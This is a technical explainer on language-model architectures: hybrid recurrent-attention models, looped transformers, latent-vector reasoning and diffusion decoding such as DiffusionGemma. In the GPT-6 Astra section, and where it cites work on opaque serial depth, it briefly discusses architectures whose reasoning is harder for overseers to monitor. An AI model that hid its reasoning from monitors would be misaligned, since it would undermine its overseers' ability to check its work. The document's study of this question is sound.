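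Linearity restricts what the update can compute. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) proposes keeping the nonlinear update and changing the training instead. A transformer first computes what the memory should contain at each position, and the recurrent network then learns each step between those memories separately. The experiments cover only toy problems, simple stories read letter by letter, and small images, so the method is far from competing with linear layers in large models.

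### Recall and state tracking

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two short Python programs as test problems, and they illustrate what each kind of layer is bad at. The first program contains a long list of bits, and the model has to give the bit at position 36. The second assigns the numbers 0 to 4 to five variables and then shuffles the numbers among them, line after line. The model has to say which number one of the variables holds at the end.

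Attention handles the list easily, but a long enough list will exceed what a recurrent state of fixed size can store. Large models without attention show the same weakness. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tests on long texts, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba scores 68.2 when the texts have 4,000 tokens and 4.7 when they have 32,000.

Tracking shuffled variables is the same problem as the shell game from the first section. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates that can add a fixed number of layers each time the input doubles in length. A transformer's single pass can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Complexity theorists conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, and if so, a transformer can't solve the shell game at every length in a single pass.

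A linear recurrent layer can play it if its update is able to swap two stored values. Take the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and set α and β to 1. The factor I − kkᵀ replaces both stored values with their average, which destroys the information about which was which. If the layer subtracts twice as much, the factor becomes

I − 2kkᵀ = I − [1 −1; −1 1] = [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows, and this matrix exchanges the two values. Olmo Hybrid's layers therefore use 2β in place of β in the erasing step. Specialists call this allowing negative eigenvalues. Mamba only scales what it has stored, and theory places it in TC⁰ along with transformers.

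Merrill and colleagues then combine the two problems. Five variables hold positions in the list of bits, the program shuffles them, and the task is to find the bit that one of them points to. They prove that a hybrid can solve this at any length with a single switch between layer types. Its recurrent layers can track the shuffling before attention looks up the bit, or attention can fetch all five bits before the recurrent layers shuffle them. A purely recurrent network doesn't have enough memory, and a transformer can't track the shuffling unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

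A second theorem shows that a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating long formulas made of "and" and "or", if it has enough blank tokens after the input to use as extra working space. The proof relies on a 1986 result that any NC¹ problem can be rewritten as a series of swaps among five objects. Attention does the rewriting, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps.

Both theorems assume an idealised form of attention and the same limit on numerical precision as Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about transformers. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained small models on all three problems. The table gives accuracy at the hardest setting, with 128 shuffles, 128 bits or both. It describes results in words where they gave no number.

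| Problem | Guessing | Transformer | Recurrent only | Hybrid | Hybrid without the doubled β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled variables | 20% | Falls quickly | Near perfect | Near perfect | 36% |
| List of bits | 50% | Near perfect | 68% | Perfect | Perfect |
| Both combined | 50% | Degrades | Degrades | Near perfect | 57% |

The models had some help because the training programs with shuffled variables included checks that revealed the current values along the way. Even so, the results in the last column are unfavorable for the hybrids that companies have released. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier hybrid from the developer of Kimi K3, don't double β, and Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids use Mamba-2. If these models benefit from their recurrent layers, it is probably not because they can play the shell game.

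### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI had already published Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of its layers attend to the whole text, and the others use a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, so three recurrent layers precede each attention layer. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer.

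The results on other tests were mixed at first. Mid-training, mentioned in the table, is a shorter phase on selected data after the main run. Developers then train the model on longer texts. Merrill and colleagues tried two ways of preparing Olmo Hybrid for longer texts. YaRN, which Olmo 3 also used, rescales the rotations that mark each token's position in the attention layers, while DroPE removes the rotations.

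| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before mid-training | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, before mid-training | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics, after mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 (YaRN), 92.2 (DroPE) |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 (YaRN), 85.0 (DroPE) |

More than half of the 14-point gain at 64,000 tokens came with the switch to DroPE, which Merrill and colleagues tried only on the hybrid. They suggest that DroPE works better with recurrent layers because those layers already carry information about word order. Because they didn't test DroPE on Olmo 3, the six-point gain with YaRN is the fairer measure of the architecture.

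The memory saving also depends on which design the hybrid is compared with. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 by 192 numbers, which takes about 1 MiB (a little over a million bytes) at two bytes per number. An attention layer with eight groups of keys and values needs 128 MiB at 32,000 tokens, so four such layers need 512 MiB. Replacing three of them with recurrent layers reduces this to about 131 MiB, a saving of nearly three quarters. But the layers that Olmo Hybrid replaced already used a sliding window, and each would need only 16 MiB with the same grouping. Compared with that design, the hybrid saves about a quarter at 32,000 tokens.

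The two models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with recurrence. Olmo Hybrid trained on an improved data mix made for the larger Olmo 3 32B, used a different learning-rate schedule, and has 7.0 billion parameters compared with Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. Its mid-training used more heavily filtered data and batches twice as large, and merged the results of two runs. An early trial with Olmo 3's original data showed similar trends, and the hybrid also reached a lower loss in smaller experiments that changed only the architecture. The recurrent layers therefore seem to help, but the 49% can't be attributed to them alone.

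Merrill and colleagues think the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more of the tasks hidden in ordinary text, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on this. At a billion parameters, doubling β, which determines whether a model can solve the shell game, made no visible difference to ordinary language modelling. Hybrids with and without the doubling scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte of text on standard tests (lower is better). The researchers acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, such as the steadier training they observed.

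In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller role for the recurrent layers. They trained seven designs under the same conditions: a plain transformer, three hybrids with sliding windows and three with recurrent layers, including Gated DeltaNet. The hybrids alternated full-attention layers one to one with the more efficient layers. All seven designs had nearly the same loss on short texts, and their long-text performance also converged with enough training.

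They then limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the recurrent layers hardly affected predictions on long documents, while limiting full attention made them much worse. This suggests that the recurrent states held little information from far back, even though nothing prevented them from holding more. The models had at most about 0.7 billion parameters. Half of their layers used full attention, so they needed the recurrent layers less than Olmo Hybrid does.

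Sliding windows of 2,048 tokens also slowed the development of long-range retrieval in these experiments. Qiao and colleagues explain that a wide window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to use text from further back. Olmo 3's window is twice as wide, so some of Olmo Hybrid's lead on long texts may come from removing the windows, and another replacement might have helped too.

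### How much attention to keep

Released hybrids vary a good deal in how much attention they keep. The figures for the Nemotron models and Kimi Linear come from Merrill and colleagues.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Share of layers with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with doubled β | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | A variant of Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
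| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% |

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) is the broadest comparison of ratios of linear to attention layers. The researchers trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, testing six kinds of linear layer in five proportions. General language modelling performance barely changed with the proportion, but recall improved as the share of attention rose, especially once there were fewer than three linear layers per attention layer. They recommend three to six linear layers per attention layer. They also found that the linear layer that performs best by itself isn't necessarily the best in a hybrid.

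*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that equal numbers of Mamba-2 and attention layers gave the best quality, though the differences were small. At a billion parameters, the loss was 2.725 with equal numbers, 2.735 with about five Mamba layers per attention layer, and 2.750 for a pure transformer. Bae and colleagues recommend the five-to-one mix as the better compromise between quality and speed. Merrill and colleagues, who used Gated DeltaNet, got slightly better results with three recurrent layers per attention layer than with one or seven, and all three mixes beat their transformer.

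The two groups disagree more about Mamba. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, a Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer at a billion parameters, while Meta's hybrids did better at the same size. The groups used different training data and layer designs, so neither result settles how Mamba would do in a much larger model.

The two studies' findings on where to place attention are mostly compatible, and both favour spreading the attention layers out. Bae and colleagues recommend the middle of the network, while Merrill and colleagues found the middle worse than regular intervals, but they tested different versions of it. Meta's best models spread their attention layers evenly across the middle depths, whereas the rejected Olmo design put nearly all of them next to one another. Bae and colleagues also warn against attention in the first layer, which made hybrids worse than either pure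 design. Olmo Hybrid avoids this by repeating a pattern of three recurrent layers followed by attention.

Hybrids can also mix the two within a layer, using attention in some heads and Mamba in others. In Meta's tests, this design averaged 54.7% accuracy on standard tasks, compared with 53.3% for alternating layers and 52.0% for the transformer.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The best-known argument against hybrids comes from a company that built them. MiniMax's M1 model had 456 billion parameters, combined linear and ordinary attention, and accepted a million tokens of context (MiniMax, 2025). Its successor, M2, uses full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) dates the post to October 25, 2025. Scholak's own team was working on hybrids and took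 the post as a possible sign that they were on the wrong track.

MiniMax's early hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but larger versions were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed. Sun still could not be sure that the test would predict real performance in a bigger model, or that the hybrid had no other undetected weaknesses. Checking would have taken a lot of computation, which hybrids are meant to reduce.

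Sun's other objection was that the software wasn't ready. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens. To get that saving in a commercial service, engineers would have to store the state at low precision without losing accuracy, reuse it when a conversation continues, and make it work with speculative decoding, in which the model drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together. Sun thought all three problems "seem solvable".

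MiniMax's reversal is weaker evidence against recurrence than it seems. Its hybrids used Lightning Attention, which fades its state at a fixed rate and can't erase individual values, so their failure is weak evidence about Gated DeltaNet. MiniMax has also published few figures on that failure. The detailed comparison in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) concerns sliding windows, which lowered the score for finding the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens from 90 to 72. Even that result may depend on the method, since MiniMax added the windows to a partly trained model and Sun believes its attention heads had already specialized. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes sliding-window hybrids that match or beat full attention, after a change that lets a head give little or no weight to any token.

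However, MiniMax has not gone back to recurrence. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention. Moonshot AI made the opposite choice with Kimi K3.

Olmo Hybrid's team ran into some of the trouble Sun had described. The model's scores dropped sharply in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, unless the developers switched off an optimisation called compilation. They suspect that compilation introduces tiny rounding differences, which build up as the recurrent state passes from token to token. Storing the state at higher precision also restored most of the lost accuracy.

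With compilation, the hybrid generated 1,422 tokens per second at a length of 32,000 tokens, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Without compilation, it generated only 1,066, but it still needed less compute for large jobs because its lower memory use let 64 GPUs handle a batch that needed 96 with Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues projected that generating text for a full course of reinforcement learning would take 58,900 GPU-hours with the hybrid and 73,800 with Olmo 3.

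The results of post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, are harder to explain. Merrill and colleagues applied most of Olmo 3's recipe to the hybrid with few changes. The final hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6 to 69.1) but lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students (10.1 to 23.5). The AIME gap had been only about three points after the first stage, which trains on long worked solutions. Training examples chosen for Olmo 3 may suit the hybrid poorly, and the serving software may have lowered its scores somewhat. Merrill and colleagues have not separated these possible causes from a weakness in the architecture itself.

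## What happens when a model runs the same layers several times?

A standard transformer can perform only as many steps in a row as it has layers before it writes a token. A looped transformer raises this limit by sending each token's vector through the same layers several times, a technique also called recurrent depth. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it.

### Inside the loop

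Most recent designs have three parts. An input block of ordinary layers turns the tokens into a representation e. A core block combines e with a hidden state s to produce a new state, and it does this r times with the same weights. An output block turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

e = P(tokens)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The best-known open example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has two input layers, four core layers and two output layers. With 32 loops of the core layers, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

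Huginn's state starts as random noise, and the core receives e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which also starts from an arbitrary point and uses the data at every step to improve it. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work at different depths. Each loop still processes all positions in a text in parallel, which preserves the transformer's main advantage in training.

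The table shows what looping saves by comparing eight layers of width 4,096 run once, the same eight run four times, and 32 separate layers. Each layer has 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million, parameters. The figures assume two bytes per number and leave out the token vectors and the work of comparing positions.

| | 8 layers, run once | 8 layers, run 4 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
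| Layers applied in sequence | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Parameters | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Memory for parameters | 3.2 GB | 3.2 GB | 12.9 GB |
| FLOPs per token | 3.2 billion | 12.9 billion | 12.9 billion |
| KV cache per token | 0.13 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |

Looping eight layers four times saves only parameter memory compared with running 32 separate layers. The key-value cache is just as large because standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Compared with running the eight layers once, looping quadruples the computation and adds no parameters. Studies of looping reach different conclusions largely because they differ in which of these comparisons they make.

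### Early results

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied a single layer repeatedly, and ALBERT, published soon afterwards, shared weights between layers to reduce the number of parameters. Interest revived in 2025 with evidence that looping helps with reasoning. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan et al., 2026) surveys this work, including an experiment in which Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues at Google compared looped models with a transformer of 24 separate layers. All the models applied 24 layers per token and were trained on 250 billion tokens.

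A model with 12 layers run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the standard model with 24 separate layers. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40. Compared with the standard model's mathematics score, eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points lower, six layers run four times scored 0.5 higher, and four layers run six times scored 4.5 lower. The results are irregular enough that the five-point lead deserves some caution. The more consistent finding is that every looped model beat an unlooped one with the same number of distinct layers.

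Geiping and colleagues made the second kind of comparison with a larger model, Huginn, by training a twin that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 1.8% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while Huginn solved 9.0%. But Huginn had used many times as much computation per token, so the comparison shows that looping can turn extra computation into better answers, but doesn't show whether looping is the best use of that computation.

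At 32 loops, Huginn uses about as much computation per token as a standard model with 50 billion parameters. After its full training on 800 billion tokens, it solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems. OLMo 2, a standard model with 7 billion parameters, solved 61.9%, although it had five times as much training data and a more carefully prepared data mix.

Looping seems to add steps of computation rather than storage for facts. On a set of elementary science questions, Huginn trailed OLMo 2 by 8.0 points, but the gap shrank to 4.2 when the prompt included a relevant fact. The gains also shrink as loops are added. On an easier science test, Huginn scored 57.2% with four loops, 66.1% with eight, 68.4% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. In a separate speed test that Le and colleagues cite, output fell from 726 tokens per second at eight loops to 380 at 16 and 201 at 32.

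Extra loops did not replace written reasoning in Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested the model on GSM8K with instructions that suppressed written working. Adding loops did not bring its accuracy close to what it achieved with written working, which was 24.9% or 38.1% depending on how strictly the answers were graded. The study also found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the hidden states, though it could not rule it out.

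### How much a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the value of a loop. They trained 116 models that all applied 20 layers per token. Four of the 20 were always separate input and output layers. The other 16 were either separate or came from running a core of eight, four or two layers two, four or eight times. They then fitted a formula that treats a looped model as if it had this many parameters:

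N_effective = N_once + r^φ · N_core

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, and N_core is the number inside it. φ would be 1 if looping a block were as good as adding separate blocks, and 0 if the extra loops were useless. The fitted value was 0.46, so a core that runs four times is equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate cores, but takes as much computation as four. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched a standard model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as a standard model with a billion.

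Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by letting two parallel residual streams mix between loops, but it fell to 0.38 when they used a common shortcut that skips part of backpropagation. They saw no consistent difference in mathematical reasoning, so at their scale they could neither confirm nor refute the advantage that Saunshi's group had found.

Looping looks better when memory is the constraint. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and standard models with equal parameters and data. The looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of benchmarks, while standard models scored 22.4 at the same size and 25.5 with 1.3 billion parameters.

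Prairie and colleagues also asked whether, for a model of fixed size, a fixed amount of training compute is better used on more loops or more text. With 140 million parameters and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the unlooped model did slightly better, scoring 7.9 against 7.6 for the looped model. With 64 times the compute, a model that looped ten times scored 16.2, against 15.0 for the unlooped model. A small model apparently gains less and less from additional text, so loops become a better use of compute when there is a lot of it.

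In these experiments, the gains from running more loops after training levelled off near the average number used in training. Le and colleagues describe small models that solved longer puzzles than any in their training data when they ran more loops, but Prairie and colleagues did not find such continued improvement in ordinary language modelling.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, built this ceiling into their formula. Their team at Meta replaced r^φ, which grows without limit, with a term that approaches a maximum:

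N_effective = N + κ₁ N_core (1 − e^(−(r−1)/κ₂))

Here κ₁ sets the maximum gain and κ₂ determines how many loops it takes to approach that maximum. They fitted both formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 for the formula with the ceiling and 0.031 for the one without it. Schwethelm and colleagues had described their formula as an approximation for small numbers of loops.

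Looping can achieve more in a mixture of experts because the router can send a token to different experts on each loop, which lets a repeated layer apply parameters that the token has not yet used. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, to an unlooped model about twice as large, using the same training compute for both.

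| Model | Relative compute per token | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 loop | 0.4 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| Looped, 2 loops | 0.8 | 30.0 | 24.1 | 43.0 |
| Looped, 3 loops | 1.1 | 41.0 | 25.6 | 46.0 |
| Looped, 4 loops | 1.5 | 41.5 | 27.1 | 46.7 |
| Looped, 5 loops | 1.8 | 41.2 | 27.0 | 46.9 |
| Unlooped, twice the size | 1.0 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 50.2 |

After three loops, the looped model nearly matches the larger model in mathematics, but by then it uses slightly more computation per token. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it never comes within 12 points of the larger model. This agrees with Huginn's results and is a serious drawback for a general-purpose assistant.

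### Obstacles in training and use

Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before they could train Huginn. In the first, every loop made the vectors at different positions more alike until the model had the same hidden state for every token. In the second, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. They solved both problems with a much lower learning rate and extra normalisation, which keeps the vectors at a steady scale.

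Prairie and colleagues traced another kind of failure to the way the old state enters each loop. They write the update as

sᵢ₊₁ = A sᵢ + B e + (the contribution of the core's layers)

If A enlarges the state by a factor of 1.2 on each loop, 32 loops enlarge it about 340-fold, much as gradients explode in a recurrent network. The Parcae design keeps every factor in A between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while an earlier design without extra normalisation trained successfully only at the lowest.

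Looping also increases the compute needed for backpropagation, because the training signal has to pass back through every loop. Huginn's developers backpropagated through only the last eight loops. The drop in φ to 0.38 suggests that such shortcuts make each loop less useful, even though they free compute for more training text.

When the model is in use, each loop has to wait for the previous one, so more loops mean a longer delay per token. The added delay can be small if each layer repeats immediately, before the chip loads the next layer. Le and colleagues cite MobileLLM, a small phone model whose 30 layers took 15.6 milliseconds to run on an iPhone 13. Running each layer twice in a row took 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 separate layers took 29.0, probably because the phone spends most of its time loading weights. Large servers that process many requests at once benefit less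 from repeating layers this way.

A model can save time by looping less on easy tokens. Huginn can stop when another loop barely changes its prediction, and its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56 when it did this. But if tokens in a batch stop after different numbers of loops, some of the hardware sits idle. Refilling the empty places in the batch raised throughput by 30 to 53% in tests on two looped models. Le and colleagues note that these tests replayed recorded stopping decisions and left out the overhead of making them.

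Tokens that stop early also leave gaps in the KV cache. Huginn fills each gap with that token's latest available keys and values. It can also shrink the cache by overwriting old entries and keeping only four loops' worth, without doing worse on the conversation test.

### Hidden vectors that pass from one token to the next

Huginn normally discards its final state after each token and starts the next token from noise. Later tokens can still use the earlier token's stored keys and values, but only at the same or later stages of processing. In public discussion, people often confuse looping with two other designs that return a hidden vector to the bottom of the network.

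*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method in which the model switches between writing tokens and working in a latent mode. In latent mode, it uses the top layer's output vector as its next input without converting it to a token first. Each of these vectors is a "continuous thought", and the model can produce several in a row before it returns to text.

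Training starts from problems with written solutions. At each stage, continuous thoughts replace another written step, until none of the written reasoning remains. Training optimizes these vectors only to help predict the text that follows, so they don't have to encode the missing sentences. The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied the procedure to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so training is less parallel than for a standard transformer.

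The full-bandwidth transformer continues to write every token but passes a hidden vector along with it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, start from how little information a token carries. With a list of 50,257 tokens, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6, bits, whereas the top layer's vector contains thousands of numbers. Their model combines the two into the next input:

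uₜ = W_H hₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the previous top-layer vector, eₜ is the new token's vector, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The token acts as a gate, controlling how much of each entry in the transformed hidden vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each written token.

Training such a model token by token would be as slow as training an LSTM. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the network in parallel, shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, and use them as inputs for another pass. In one experiment, 75% of the training batches had a single pass, 22% had two and 3% had three. The model stayed stable over hundreds of generated tokens, but without the three-pass batches it became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training.

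Their models had a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They performed about as well as standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text, and sometimes wrote shorter reasoning. Part of this gain comes from extra computation, since the mix above averages 1.28 passes per batch.

| Design | What repeats | What returns to the bottom of the network | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
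| Looped transformer | The core block, several times per token | Only the chosen token | Every token |
| COCONUT | The whole network, once per continuous thought | A hidden vector in place of a token | Stops in latent mode |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The whole network, once per token | A hidden vector together with the token | Every token |

In a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops, the longest hidden chain of computation has a fixed length. In COCONUT it grows with the number of continuous thoughts, and in a full-bandwidth transformer it can run through the whole text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates both from standard designs. But a looped model can easily be changed so that its chain also grows with the text. Geiping and colleagues did this to Huginn without retraining it, by starting each token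 from the previous token's final state instead of noise, and the model needed one or two fewer loops on average.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information reported at the start of September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that only part of the model is looped. Several OpenAI researchers objected to the tone of The Information's report but indirectly confirmed its claim by saying that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to give more details later and, as quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

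OpenAI's formal documents contain less about the architecture. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but nobody has shown that looping is the cause. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" a week after the release, and the technology site Sify reports that he considers the link between looping and hidden reasoning weak.

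Press accounts give efficiency as the motive for looping, though they sometimes misdescribe it. Running all of a model's layers twice doubles the computation per token, so looping saves computation only if the model then writes fewer than half as many tokens, or if the looped model replaces a larger one. Kahn writes that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, which is true only under one of those conditions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra uses far fewer reasoning tokens. Shorter reasoning would also leave fewer entries in the KV cache.

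Saving memory is a less obvious motive for a company with large data centres. According to the formula from Chen and colleagues, for a fixed training budget, two loops work best when the parameters have to fit in 3 gigabytes, but with 10 gigabytes it is better to use more experts and no looping. However, their models were far smaller than Astra, and the formula predicts loss on text, where looping helps least. Geiping and colleagues mention that looping also helps in large clusters, because a looped model does more computation per parameter, so the chips spend less time exchanging data during training.

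OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4, so Pachocki's statement doesn't give an exact depth for Astra. It does suggest much less looping than in Huginn, where 32 loops turn eight stored layers into 132. Astra could stay within the limit by running most of its layers twice or a small group of them more often. OpenAI's announcement and system card don't specify which layers repeat, how many times they run, whether that number varies by token, or whether any hidden state passes directly to the next token.

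## Can language models do without left-to-right generation, or without the transformer altogether?

Every language model described so far writes text one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead drafts a whole block of text and refines it over several passes. The best-documented example is DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026 with downloadable weights. It changes the order of writing but still has a transformer at its core. Some researchers want to replace the transformer itself, but they have tested their designs on language only at a small scale.

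### How DiffusionGemma writes

To train a diffusion language model, developers corrupt a random share of the tokens in real text and have the network restore the originals. Many such models replace the chosen tokens with a blank symbol called a mask. DiffusionGemma replaces them with tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary of 262,000. To generate text, the model starts from pure noise and reverses the corruption, much as image generators do.

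According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team started from the trained weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. Retraining used less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The retrained model can still generate text left to right.

The model first processes the prompt as an ordinary transformer would and stores the keys and values in a KV cache. It then fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens. In each pass, every position on the canvas attends to the cached text and to the whole canvas, including later positions. The network outputs a probability for every possible token at each position, and the software draws one candidate per position.

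The candidates are drawn independently, so neighbouring words may not match. If the network gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" similar probabilities, it may well draw "New Angeles". The software therefore keeps only the candidates from the positions where the network is least uncertain. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.2 for a choice between two tokens at 95% and 5%. The software goes through the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts each candidate as long as the entropies at the positions already accepted total no more than 0.1.

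Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5. The first three add up to 0.09, so the software still accepts the fourth. The total is then 0.29, so it rejects the fifth, replaces the token there with a new random one, and begins the next pass. The software accepts at least one position in every pass. An accepted token can still change, because the network predicts every position on the canvas again each time.

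Redrawing a token would throw away whatever the network had worked out about that position, so the model also passes on a vector of soft guesses:

z = FFW(Σᵥ pᵥ Eᵥ)

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, Eᵥ is that token's vector, and FFW is a small feed-forward block. If a position is 60% "red" and 40% "dark", it passes on a blend of the two vectors in those proportions, and the next pass adds this blend to the vector of the token now in that position. The blends are not text, but in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) reduced them to a few tokens per position without hurting performance.

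The passes stop when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens have not changed since the previous pass. The limit is 48 passes, but about 12 are usually enough. The model then processes the finished block once more to add it to the KV cache. After that, the block's tokens are fixed and the model starts the next canvas. Long answers are therefore still generated one block at a time.

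Within a block, the model can write in an order quite unlike a person's. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it had marked everything beyond position 55 as empty after one pass, before it had filled in most of the words. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, it often fixes the main loop first and the variables above it later. Engels and colleagues also asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

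### Speed and quality

When an ordinary left-to-right model writes for a single user, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, leaving most of its arithmetic circuits idle. Diffusion uses those circuits to process many positions at once. A DiffusionGemma pass handles 256 positions and takes only 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 step that handles one. Much of the extra time is spent loading experts, since the 256 tokens together need about 84 different experts per layer, compared with eight for a single token. On average, each pass yields nearly 20 finished tokens.

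The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, which uses speculative decoding, on tests where both reason before answering. The second column gives DiffusionGemma's scores when it writes left to right. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, which does not disclose the model's size. Google estimated Mercury 2's speed through a public service.

| Test | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
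|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | — |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

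DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 and scores lower on every test, though only slightly lower on easy mathematics. The second column shows how the same DiffusionGemma weights score when they write left to right. On AIME, this recovers 15 of the 19 lost points, so parallel writing seems to cause most of the loss there. In programming, it recovers only about two of the eight lost points, which suggests that the retraining caused most of the loss. AIME has just 30 problems, so its exact split is unreliable.

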